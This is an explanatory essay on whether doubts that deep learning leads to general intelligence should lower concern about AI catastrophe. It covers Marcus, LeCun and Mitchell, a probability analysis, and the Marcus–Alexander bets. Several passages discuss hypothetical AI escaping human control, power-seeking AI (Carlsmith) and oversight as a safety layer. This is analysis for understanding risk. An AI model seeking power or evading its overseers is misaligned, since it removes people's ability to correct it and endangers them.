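# Whether doubting deep learning's path to general intelligence should lower concern about AI danger

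## The critics, their case against deep learning, and the kinds of danger at issue

Deep learning is the technique behind nearly all the artificial intelligence (AI) in wide use today. For more than a decade, some scientists have argued that it will not, at least on its own, lead to machines with the general intelligence of a human. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best known of these critics, does not find this reassuring, though many people do, reasoning that machines that will not become very capable will not become very dangerous. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology, asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful models. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, an essay published the same week, he told puzzled readers that his beliefs had not changed and that he still regarded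 language models as an "off-ramp" on the road to artificial general intelligence.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, uses the same image for the same models. Yet in a 2023 interview with TIME, published as *Yann LeCun*, he saw "certainly no existential risk" in current systems, and he has called such fears "preposterous". Two scientists with similar views of language models thus disagreed almost completely about how worried to be.

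### Deep learning, scaling and general intelligence

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. The first layer receives numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit adds up the numbers that reach it, giving each connection its own weight, and passes a result to the next layer. The last layer produces an output, such as the label "cat". The weights start out random. For each training example, an algorithm called back-propagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough examples, the outputs are mostly right, even for many pictures not in the training set.

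Deep learning means training networks with many layers on large amounts of data. In *Deep Learning*, his fullest statement of the technical case against it, Marcus (2018) stressed that "deep" refers to the number of layers, not to how deeply a system understands anything.

A large language model (LLM) is a deep learning system that developers train to predict text, then train further to follow instructions or to act as an agent, carrying out tasks with other software. OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on one. Scaling means improving these models by increasing their size, data and computing power, without a new kind of design. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model's error in predicting text fell along a smooth curve as each of these quantities grew. They called this pattern a scaling law, and it gave companies a reason to expect that spending more on larger models would produce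 better ones.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth, flexibility and reliability of human intelligence. Definitions vary. LeCun dislikes the term because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised, and he prefers "human-level AI". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work.

### The people

Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, began by studying how children learn language and later founded a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. His frequent co-author Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at the same university, has spent his career on commonsense reasoning, which relies on everyday knowledge that people use without noticing. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, studies abstraction and analogy and has long questioned whether high test scores show that a machine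 understands anything.

LeCun fits the group awkwardly because he criticises language models but wants to replace them with neural networks of another design. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning. He was Meta's chief AI scientist for years and now chairs a start-up, AMI Labs.

Here, "capability skeptic" means anyone who doubts that deep learning, at least on its own, will lead to general intelligence, regardless of how dangerous they think AI is.

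Many of the replies came from alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most pessimistic of the well-known ones, expects a superintelligent system to escape human control and kill everyone. Hinton and Bengio, LeCun's fellow laureates, have also come to fear that humans could lose control of AI.

### The technical case

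Marcus's doubt stems from an experiment he ran in 1997. He trained small networks to copy a number, f(x) = x. He entered each number in binary, with one input unit per digit, so 7 switched on the units for 4, 2 and 1. All the training examples were even. The trained networks copied even numbers correctly, including some that were not in the training examples, but failed on odd numbers. For example, an input of 15 gave 14.

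The failure is easy to see in binary, where fifteen is 1111 and fourteen is 1110. Every even number ends in 0, so the correct value for the last output was 0 throughout training, and nothing in the examples tied that output to the last input. Two rules fit the training data equally well, "copy the number" and "copy the number but end in 0". Marcus objected that people leap to the first rule but his networks never did, even when he added units and layers. He argued from this that neural networks were good at interpolating between known examples but bad at extrapolating beyond them.

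He argued in the 2018 paper that far larger networks had the same weakness twenty years later. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had trained a system to play the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and admirers credited it with discovering the strategy of digging a tunnel through the wall. Researchers at the company Vicarious then moved the paddle to a different height, or put an extra wall in the middle of the screen, and a successor of DeepMind's system failed. In another test, Robin Jia and Percy Liang gave sixteen reading programs passages to answer questions about. When they added a distracting sentence to the passages, average accuracy fell from 75 percent to 36 percent.

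Marcus put particular weight on compositional reasoning, the ability to combine known parts in new ways. Someone who hears "John pilked a football to Mary" can immediately say "Eliza pilked the ball to Alec" without knowing what pilking is. In 2017, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that the recurrent networks then in use, which processed sentences word by word, did well when test items resembled the training items but failed badly when the task required systematic recombination. Marcus's 2018 paper lists ten limits, including the need for vast amounts of data, the inability to tell cause from correlation, and the difficulty of seeing why a network gave a particular answer. Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far" or otherwise describe only a limit of practice to date, which makes the paper more cautious than its reputation suggests.

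He and Davis then wrote *Rebooting AI* (2019), a book for general readers about what was missing. In InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*, they gave the example of a robot waiter, which should know, without being told, not to hand a guest a broken glass. They wanted programs to start with some built-in knowledge of time, space and causality and to reason explicitly about how concepts relate. They thought that learning each task separately from data would not produce anything like human-level intelligence.

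The critics soon turned to language models. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, by giving it story openings to continue. In the best-known case, the reader pours a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice. The mixture looks fine, and the reader is very thirsty but cannot smell it because of a cold. GPT-3 ended its continuation with "You are now dead."

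Grape juice is harmless, and shops sell the mixture. Marcus and Davis attributed GPT-3's answer to word statistics. In the training text, phrases about being unable to smell a drink and swallowing it anyway tend to come before a death. A system with a model of the world, meaning an internal account of what things are and do, would have worked out whether the two juices were safe together. They also reported that GPT-3 got the answer right when they recast the story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. Marcus and Davis thought this made matters worse, because a user cannot know in advance which wording will work, though optimists could take it as proof that GPT-3 had the knowledge.

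The examples show that such failures happened, but they are weak evidence of how often GPT-3 failed. OpenAI had not given the two men access, so a colleague ran a small number of prompts for them. They acknowledged that they had designed the prompts to be hard and had dropped those that a game built on GPT-3 handled sensibly.

Marcus turned to scaling itself in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), an essay whose title became shorthand for the whole position. He objected that Kaplan's curve measures how well a model predicts words, and that a model can get better at this without comprehending more. He also argued that the curve is only an observed regularity, like Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, which held for decades and then arguably slowed. He cited work from Google and DeepMind in which larger models became more fluent but only slightly more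 truthful, if at all.

That last point concerns hallucination, in which a system produces fluent but false statements. Training on text favours likely next words, and a likely sentence may well be untrue. In one of Marcus's examples, a system that OpenAI had built to reduce such problems claimed that, according to some experts, eating a sock helps the brain recover from meditation. He proposed neurosymbolic or hybrid AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules, logic or programs. A rule such as f(x) = x applies to any number, even one unlike any earlier example.

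LeCun reaches a similar conclusion about language models for different reasons. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he defines a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. A machine with such a model can try out plans before acting. He says a pure language model has no world model, and because developers can tune it only for the questions they think of, there is always a long tail of other questions on which it suddenly "looks totally stupid". He wants neural networks that learn from video and other sensory data and predict an abstract summary of what comes next rather than every pixel.

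Newer models no longer make many of the specific mistakes in this history, but people still dispute how much that weakens the general case against deep learning.

### Not alone, not soon, not ever

The claim that deep learning will not lead to AGI can mean several things, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion.

Marcus's central claim is that deep learning alone will not lead to AGI. In 2018 he compared it to a power screwdriver, useful in a workshop that also needs hammers and pliers, and he never proposed abandoning it. In *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* (Hendrix, 2022), he said that the "wall" in his title could mean either that no further progress was possible or that there was a serious obstacle to get around, and that he had meant something closer to the second. His claim doesn't imply a date for AGI, which could arrive quickly if somebody supplied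 the missing part.

It is also hard to test, because there is no agreed definition of "alone". Marcus counts AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a hybrid because it combined a neural network with a classical search through possible moves. LeCun likewise says that systems which generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them are "no longer pure LLMs". If such a system succeeded, its success could count for scaling or for the critics, depending on how "alone" is defined.

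A claim about *time* is different, because someone could hold it while believing that scaling will eventually work. LeCun makes such a claim openly. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he said in April 2026 that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it. Marcus has been less definite. He did not expect rapidly self-improving machines in the near term, but he wrote in the subtitle of his March 2023 essay that superintelligence "may or may not be imminent".

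Marcus and LeCun both think AGI is possible. Marcus told Hendrix that "none of these problems are impossible," and LeCun has "no question" that machines will some day match humans in every domain. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith do think AGI is impossible. They argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that the human mind is a kind of complex system that no one can model mathematically well enough to build its equal. This is a minority position, and it is a mistake to quote Marcus or LeCun in support of it.

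### Kinds and sizes of harm

The term "AI risk" is just as ambiguous. It can mean misuse, where people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. Marcus's examples of misuse in 2023 came largely from Europol, the European Union's police agency, which had warned that language models would help criminals write convincing phishing messages, impersonate people and spread terrorist propaganda.

Careless deployment can cause accidents even when nobody intends harm. A hospital might rely on a program that misreads dirt on an image as disease, or a company might let an unreliable chatbot operate its other software. Marcus called the source of this danger "mediocre AI", meaning systems that are unreliable but widely deployed. He thinks a system's power matters most, and that this power often depends on what the system can access, since a single fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world.

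Loss of control is harm from an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. Yudkowsky and Hinton mainly mean this kind of danger, usually from a machine smarter than its makers. The line between loss of control and accidents is blurry, since a badly supervised program of modest ability can also do things nobody intended. The difference is whether people can still switch it off and repair the damage.

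The size of a harm is separate from its kind. Extinction means that no humans are left, while a catastrophe is mass harm short of that. Marcus sets his threshold for catastrophe at an incident that kills at least one percent of the population, or about 80 million people today. In the 2023 essay he imagined terrorists using language models to help start a nuclear war or release a pathogen worse than covid-19, and conceded that humans might not literally be "wiped from the earth". That would be catastrophic misuse, and it doesn't require AGI. A machine that escaped its operators' control, on the other hand, might do only minor damage before someone shut it down.

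Marcus grew more alarmed about AI, though his opinion of the technology did not change. In 2018 he wrote that apocalyptic fears seemed "for now" to belong to science fiction, and he worried most that researchers would get stuck on the wrong method. A year later he and Davis were still more concerned about losing AI's potential benefits than about its misuse. In 2023 he signed the letter and attributed his greater concern to the models' spread: they had left the laboratory, criminals had learned of them, and companies were connecting them to many other systems.

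## The argument that doubt about deep learning should lower concern

The step from a low opinion of deep learning to a low estimate of the danger from AI needs three premises:

1. Only a generally intelligent AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Deep learning will not produce general intelligence.
3. No other method will produce it within the period that matters.

If all three are true, AI will not cause a catastrophe in that period. Nobody can be certain of them, so the reasonable conclusion is only that such a catastrophe is very unlikely.

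The technical case against deep learning supports only premise 2, which cannot establish the conclusion alone. If premise 1 is false, a machine without general intelligence might still help somebody start an epidemic. If premise 3 is false, general intelligence arrives anyway, perhaps from a hybrid system. People who make this argument in public rarely state all three premises, and they often leave unclear whether they mean the next ten years or the next thousand.

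### Melanie Mitchell and the Munk Debate

Mitchell argued for calm in a 2019 essay for The New York Times. She was replying to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns that a superintelligent machine with the wrong objective would defeat us. In one of his examples, a climate-control system designed to restore carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level concludes that it should reduce the human population to zero.

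Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, claimed that general AI would take "many decades, if not centuries", because human intelligence is hard to separate from emotions, desires and a sense of self. Her claim covers general intelligence by any route, so it replaces premises 2 and 3, and she did not need to discuss the faults of deep learning.

She also argued that a generally intelligent machine would not behave like Russell's climate system, which is clever enough to overpower humanity but lacks the common sense to see that people don't want to die. Mitchell thinks general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgment, and that a machine would acquire these along with its goals by living among people. She borrowed an analogy from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who doubted that a thinking computer would be able to add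 fast. Human neurons carry out elaborate calculations, but people cannot use them directly to add up a grocery bill. A thinking machine might similarly be unable to use its own fast circuits directly. She admitted that she could not prove any of this.

This second argument does not depend on doubting deep learning. The usual objection is that a machine could understand what people want without pursuing it. This objection rests on what alignment researchers call the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. But as one commenter on Karl's post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* observed, a machine that understands a goal may or may not follow it. The thesis therefore shows that Russell's machine is possible, but not how likely anyone is to build one.

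Mitchell debated Russell on a similar motion in a podcast in 2021. In June 2023, she and LeCun opposed the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at the Munk Debate, a public event in Toronto. Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist who had helped lead the campaign for a pause in AI development, supported it.

The Hub, a Canadian news outlet, interviewed all four beforehand, and Mitchell gave her reasons for something close to premise 1. She thought AI could spread disinformation, magnify biases and perhaps disrupt economies, but that none of this would threaten humanity's existence. The only existential threat she found plausible was a malicious person using AI as a weapon, and she doubted even that because a society's institutions and technologies form layers of protection.

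Mitchell's reasons are stronger as arguments against an existential threat than against a catastrophe. The interviewer had defined an existential threat as the end of civilisation or a setback from which it could never recover. A society resilient enough to avoid that could still suffer an attack that killed 80 million people, Marcus's threshold for catastrophe. Mitchell also declined to guess what AI would be like in 500 years, so her confidence applies to the near future.

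LeCun was on Mitchell's side of the debate but gave a different argument. He compared AI safety to the safety of jet engines, which engineers achieved through long, careful work, and said that if people could not make human-level AI safe, they would not build it. He told The Hub that anyone who expected scaling to bring language models to human level should regard the resulting systems as "intrinsically unsafe". He did not expect scaling to do so, and bet that such models would disappear within five years, replaced by more controllable designs. His doubt about language models therefore reassures him mainly about which kind of general intelligence will arrive. In *p(doom)*, Marcus called LeCun's case for obedient machines circular because it assumes that engineers can build a brilliant machine that never tries to dominate people, which is the point in dispute.

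Bengio, on the other side, agreed with the skeptics that current systems lacked some ingredients of intelligence, which he called System 2, a psychologists' term for slow, deliberate reasoning. But he rejected premise 3, because many researchers were working on those ingredients and he thought they might need a few years or a few decades.

About two-thirds of the audience supported the motion before the debate. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of three percentage points against it, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners under the event's rules, though a large majority still supported the motion. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the final votes by email, and the three-point shift could easily reflect who replied.

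### The Brookings version

Two years later the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published a fuller version of the argument, *Are AI existential risks real* (2025). It supported premise 2 with reports that ever-larger training runs were bringing diminishing returns, and with a survey in which most AI researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. For premise 1, it argued that existing systems were narrow, so the harm from one that pursued the wrong goal would be "limited in scope", even if dire. Brookings judged general intelligence to be remote and saw no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research as well as an ordinary human technician, though the latter judgement has quickly become outdated.

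Brookings offered much less support for premise 3. It cited several scientists who think current methods need something more, including Marcus, LeCun and the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, who want agents that learn from their own experience. Their proposals give reasons to doubt that language models are enough, but they are also research programmes that their supporters hope will succeed where language models fail. Brookings gave little reason to think that all of them would take a long time, apart from LeCun's guess of "years, maybe decades".

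A "narrow" system is also not necessarily "limited in scope." If a program that can only manage an electricity grid failed, it could black out a country.

### The argument in probabilities

Because the premises are uncertain, it helps to put the argument in terms of probability. Let G mean that general intelligence arrives within the chosen period, and let C mean that AI causes a catastrophe in that period. P(C|G) is the probability of catastrophe if general intelligence arrives, and P(C|not G) is the probability if it does not. Either G happens or it doesn't, so the total probability of catastrophe is the sum of two parts:

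P(C) = P(G) · P(C|G) + (1 − P(G)) · P(C|not G)

Premise 1 means that P(C|not G) is close to zero. Premises 2 and 3 together mean that P(G) is small.

Suppose, for illustration, that catastrophe has a probability of 0.2 if general intelligence arrives and 0.01 if it does not. Someone who gives general intelligence an even chance of arriving gets a total probability of catastrophe of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.105. If critics of deep learning persuade this person to lower the chance of general intelligence to 0.1, the total falls to 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.029, a drop of nearly three-quarters.

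If AI without general intelligence is more dangerous, with P(C|not G) at 0.05, the same change of mind about deep learning lowers the total only from 0.125 to 0.065, or by about half.

| Illustrative risk if general intelligence does not arrive | Total risk when P(G) = 0.5 | Total risk when P(G) = 0.1 | Total risk when P(G) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.029 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.065 | 0.05 |

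Rearranging the formula makes the reason plain:

P(C) = P(C|not G) + P(G) · [P(C|G) − P(C|not G)]

The term in square brackets is the extra danger that general intelligence brings. As long as it is positive, lowering P(G) lowers the total, so doubt about general intelligence is a reason for less concern, even for somebody who rejects premise 1. But the total can't fall below P(C|not G), the risk that remains without general intelligence. On the second set of numbers, somebody certain that general intelligence will never come would still face a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe.

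Marcus made nearly the same distinction in his essay on p(doom), the informal term for the probability that AI wipes out humanity. He separated the probability of doom given superintelligence from the probability of catastrophe given widespread adoption of AI, and argued that people should worry about the second whatever they think of the first. His distinction does not match the formula exactly, because companies could adopt AI widely with or without general intelligence.

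P(C|not G) also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Mitchell's points about resilience may justify a figure near zero if C means extinction, but the figure must be higher if C includes any event that kills one percent of humanity.

A similar calculation, also with invented numbers, shows how much premise 3 matters. Suppose deep learning alone has a 10 percent chance of producing general intelligence in the period and, if it fails, some other method has a 30 percent chance. The probability that general intelligence does not arrive is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so P(G) is 0.37. Someone who is 90 percent sure that deep learning alone will fail can justify a P(G) as low as 0.1 only if the chance of any other method succeeding is practically zero. A common mistake is to set P(G) that low without considering other methods.

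The example changes P(G) and holds everything else fixed, but in reality the other quantities may change with it. If general intelligence arrived later, researchers might have more time to make it safe, which would lower P(C|G). Companies that believed their systems were harmless might also deploy them more carelessly, which would raise P(C|not G).

### A permanent plateau

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, examine doubt about capability over a much longer period. They start from the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if so, they will destroy humanity. By destruction they mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to control their own destiny. They then ask how humanity could survive and describe four ways:

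- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Predicting a technical plateau is a much stronger claim than Marcus's. It means that researchers will not work out how to build an AI system capable of destroying humanity within a few thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues also interpret a plateau as ruling out AI that a terrorist group could use to destroy humanity. If language models stopped improving tomorrow but could already give such a group that power, this would not be a technical plateau in their sense.

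The simplest argument for a plateau is that the idea of superintelligence makes no sense. Intelligence involves many abilities, such as learning, reasoning and creativity, and there may be no single scale on which a machine could rank above a human overall. Cappelen and colleagues note the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reply that a mind with exactly the thoughts of a human, running a trillion times faster, would be superintelligent in a clear sense.

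One of their three objections to the idea of a technical plateau is recursive self-improvement. Once AI systems reach roughly human level, people can use them to improve AI, and each improvement speeds up the next.

Another objection does not depend on superintelligence. Laboratories might develop human-level AI and run millions of copies, and people might put those copies in charge of weapons systems and large parts of the economy. Competition between humans and these machines could end in destruction even if no single machine was smarter than a person. This scenario, called "supernumerosity", matters because some skeptics accept that machines may match humans but see no reason to expect them to go far beyond that.

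Both objections depend on AI reaching human level, but Marcus thinks deep learning alone will not get it there. Only the remaining objection addresses that doubt directly. In it, Cappelen and colleagues point out that language models have improved predictably with more computing power, as scaling laws suggest, and have gained new abilities. Marcus's objection that scaling curves measure only word prediction applies here too.

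Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge opposing arguments, including the view that scaling will never produce planning and the worry that developers will run out of human-written text to train on. They answer that such limits may be better evidence about the next few decades than about the next few millennia. This is a good answer to anyone who claims that progress will plateau permanently. A new architecture that takes 80 years to invent is a minor delay over thousands of years, even though it is a serious obstacle for companies today. However, the answer concedes something to skeptics who make claims only about the next few decades, which is the period most policy debates concern.

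The paper's fifth section combines these possibilities into an overall estimate. It treats the four ways of surviving as layers of protection, so humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. The calculation multiplies the chance that there is no technical plateau by the chance that a ban fails given no plateau, and so on through alignment and oversight. If each layer has a 50 percent chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 percent. A pessimist who gives each layer a 10 percent chance gets about 66 percent, while a strong optimist who gives each layer 90 percent gets one in ten thousand.

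The final estimate is therefore proportional to the chance that AI does not hit a permanent technical plateau. Someone who raises the odds of a plateau from 50 to 90 percent, and keeps 50 percent for each of the other three layers, cuts the chance that this layer fails from 50 to 10 percent and the total risk from 6.25 to 1.25 percent. But the pessimist, who gives each of the other layers a 90 percent chance of failing, could be just as confident in a plateau and still put the risk of destruction at about 7 percent (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

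Cappelen and colleagues also point out that an optimist who gives the two plateaus together an 80 percent chance is left with a 20 percent chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the probability of destruction under 5 percent, the optimist must also believe that alignment or oversight would work at least 75 percent of the time. Cappelen and colleagues consider it unreasonable to be 90 percent confident in every layer. Their own view that the risk is at least about 5 percent still depends on judgement, since multiplying the odds for each layer doesn't show what those odds should be.

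Unlike the formula with G and C, this calculation has no minimum risk, so its total can reach zero. This is because a technical plateau is defined to exclude any AI capable of destroying humanity. A skeptic who uses the calculation has to defend that whole definition, and evidence that language models reason badly supports only a small part of it.

### Carlsmith's premise about timing

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built a similar calculation with a date in it. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concerns AI systems that seek power in ways their makers did not intend, and asks how likely they are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the question into six claims, each conditional on the ones before it:

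1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with the relevant abilities.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that will not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways and cause great damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
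6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave the claim about timing a probability of 65 percent, and multiplying the probabilities of all six claims gave an overall estimate of about 5 percent. He later raised that estimate to more than 10 percent. Doubt about capability mainly affects the timing claim. A skeptic who lowered its probability from 65 to 13 percent and accepted his other original figures would get an overall estimate of about 1 percent.

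The limits of language models matter more to Carlsmith's timing claim, which has a 2070 deadline, than to whether AI will plateau for thousands of years. If those limits take 60 years to overcome, the timing claim is false. But Carlsmith's systems need to outperform the best humans only at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They must also make plans and understand their own situation well enough to carry them out. They do not need to be generally intelligent, and a machine might meet these requirements while still making mistakes about physical objects that a child would not. Evidence that AI lacks common sense therefore counts less against Carlsmith's timing claim than against the arrival of AGI.

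His total also leaves out deliberate misuse by people. Someone who gave the timing claim zero probability would rule out danger from power-seeking AI before 2070, but would still need a separate estimate of the risk from terrorists and careless operators.

### Lower probability and lower priority

Brookings concluded that existential risk was not the most urgent priority for AI research and that policymakers with limited resources should focus mostly on more pressing harms. It did not claim that the risk was zero, and it said that work on misaligned systems should continue. Its conclusion is about priority, which depends on the probability of harm, the possible size of that harm, the time needed to prepare, and the good that the same money could do elsewhere.

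In comments that Marcus quoted, Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student who works on estimates of AI risk, explained that a probability matters to policy because it affects how much people will sacrifice to reduce the danger. Englander suggests first finding the thresholds at which a decision would change. Suppose a government would pay for safety research if the risk was above 1 percent and would halt AI development if it was above 10 percent. In the first example above, doubt about deep learning lowered the risk from 10.5 to 2.9 percent, so the government would no longer halt development but would still pay for research.

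Mitchell described Bostrom and Russell's argument for acting early, which is that even a small probability of superintelligence in the foreseeable future would justify preparing now because the possible harm is so large. She replied that without a better understanding of intelligence, speculation about superintelligence "cannot serve as a basis" for policy. She objects to the quality of the estimates as much as to their size. Marcus accepts that nobody can calculate p(doom) precisely, but he thinks this should not reassure anyone. If an estimate is unreliable, the true risk could be higher or lower than it suggests.

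People also disagree about timing. Brookings thought there was "plenty of time" to solve the alignment problem because general intelligence was remote. Bengio told The Hub that he would be worried even if superhuman AI was 20 years away, because governments had taken decades to do very little about climate change. They could agree on the date and still disagree about when to start work, since that also depends on how long the work will take. A 20-year wait leaves plenty of slack if making general intelligence safe takes five years, but the work is already late if it takes 30.

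## How the doubts about deep learning have fared

Premise 2, that deep learning will not produce general intelligence, will stay open until somebody uses deep learning to build a generally intelligent machine or everybody stops trying. But skeptics have made many narrower claims about what neural networks cannot do, and most of those are old enough to check. Alignment researchers are referring to these claims when they reply that neural networks keep doing what skeptics said they couldn't. Marcus and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, have argued about them since 2022. Both men published their prompts and predictions, so their dispute is unusually easy to follow.

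### The prompts of 2020

In January 2020 Marcus typed the beginnings of stories into GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and published its continuations. When a story added one trophy to two on a table, GPT-2 gave the total as five. When a character left his keys in a pub and went home, it placed the keys "on that old genie in a little tower in England". It correctly wrote that a person who grew up in Athens speaks Greek, but it also wrote that a native of Mykonos speaks fluent Creole. Marcus described GPT-2 as a huge experiment on whether a system can learn everything from data with nothing built in. He concluded that the experiment had so far failed and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

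OpenAI released GPT-3 a few months later, and Marcus and Davis wrote the article in which it treated grape juice as deadly. They also gave it a prompt about a lawyer with stained trousers, and GPT-3 continued the story by sending the lawyer to court in a bathing suit. When another prompt described a host whose table was too wide for the doorway, GPT-3 had the host saw the door in half.

Alexander retested both sets of prompts in June 2022, after readers asked why he was so confident that a slightly better language model would fix most of the mistakes made by DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he gave the prompts, word for word, to a newer version of GPT-3. Of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, the newer model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He gave it four and a half out of six on the prompts that the original GPT-3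 had failed. In the newer model's answers, the host took the legs off the table. The lawyer still wore the bathing suit but had some excuses ready for the judge, so Alexander gave that answer half a mark.

Alexander thought the dispute followed a cycle. Marcus shows that a new model fails at a trivial task and argues that the task needs real intelligence. A bigger model of the same kind then does the task, and Marcus finds a slightly harder one. Alexander advised anyone unimpressed by an AI to wait a year or two. He did not claim to have refuted Marcus, and pointed out that programmers could stop ELIZA, a primitive chatbot, from saying hello in the middle of a conversation without bringing it any closer to thinking.

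Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to get any given example right. But he and Davis had sorted their examples into general problems, such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects, and he thought none of those was solved.

Davis also pointed out that Alexander had retested only the prompts that the older model got wrong, so he could not have noticed right answers turning into wrong ones. Language models pick their words partly at random, so a model that gets each prompt right half the time will seem to fix half of its failures if someone asks again. When Davis ran the full set of questions on the newer model, he found fewer absurd answers and some corrections, but also some backsliding. His criticism is good, though he and Marcus had chosen their prompts in a way that was biased in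 the opposite direction.

Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in GPT-4 within a day, if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and GPT-4 was basically the same design with more data. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. In his second post, Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he compared the models' sizes with the brain's. GPT-2 had about one billion weights, GPT-3 had about 100 billion, and the human brain might have the equivalent of 100 trillion, a figure Alexander himself called irresponsible. He argued that if GPT-3, 1,000 times smaller than a brain, reasons better than GPT-2, 100,000 times smaller, then GPT-3's remaining mistakes are poor evidence about what a brain-sized network would do.

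Marcus blamed the mistakes on a missing world model. Alexander suspected that enough pattern-matching becomes a world model. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73 percent, compared with GPT-3's 63 percent, and he pointed out that five-year-olds are not missing a part of the brain that adults have. One child is a very small sample, but the example shows that silly mistakes can come from a weak ability as well as a missing one.

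He ended with five forecasts:

- Before 2030, a language model based on deep learning will be significantly better than those of 2022, by Marcus's own admission (97 percent).
- Before 2030, such a model will make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps beating a ten-year-old (66 percent).
- The first AGI will descend in some important way from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 (90 percent).
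- It will also do without the neurosymbolic additions that Marcus recommends (66 percent).
- It will need no further paradigm shift of any kind, beyond things like sensors and longer inputs (40 percent).

The last figure matters most for premise 2. Even Alexander, who was arguing against Marcus, thought it more likely than not that scaling the methods of 2022 would fall short without some new idea.

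GPT-4 came out in March 2023. One user gave it 15 of the problems that Marcus had shown GPT-3 getting wrong, and it solved them. Marcus answered in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, from about December 2024, that the published examples were presumably in the training data by then, and that a model can learn an example without overcoming the class of errors it illustrates. He wrote that none of the weaknesses he and Davis had listed in 2020 had been "remotely robustly solved".

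In October 2026 Alexander reviewed the record again in an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, another doubter. He recalled the trophies and noted that GPT-4 could add two and one, that GPT-5 could do harder problems, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had recently solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. (OpenAI has claimed this solution for its model.) Alexander concluded that people should expect each generation to beat the last, and that nobody has a compelling argument for any particular ceiling. His summary slightly oversimplifies the record. He wrote that both GPT-2 and GPT-3 had failed on problems like the trophies, but the version of GPT-3 that he tested in June 2022 had already answered "three". His conclusion also leaves open the possibility that the ceiling is at or below human level.

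### Five pictures

One of the readers who objected in 2022, a commenter called Vitor, thought that DALL-E 2's mistakes went to the heart of the matter because drawing a described scene correctly requires a model of the world. He and Alexander bet $100 on it. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available image generator five prompts:

1. in stained glass, a woman standing in a library while a raven perches on her shoulder and holds a key in its beak
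2. an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
3. a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
4. an astronaut holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
5. a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The generator would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten was correct in every detail. DALL-E 2 scored zero, usually because it drew the right objects but attached properties to the wrong ones, such as putting the lipstick on the astronaut.

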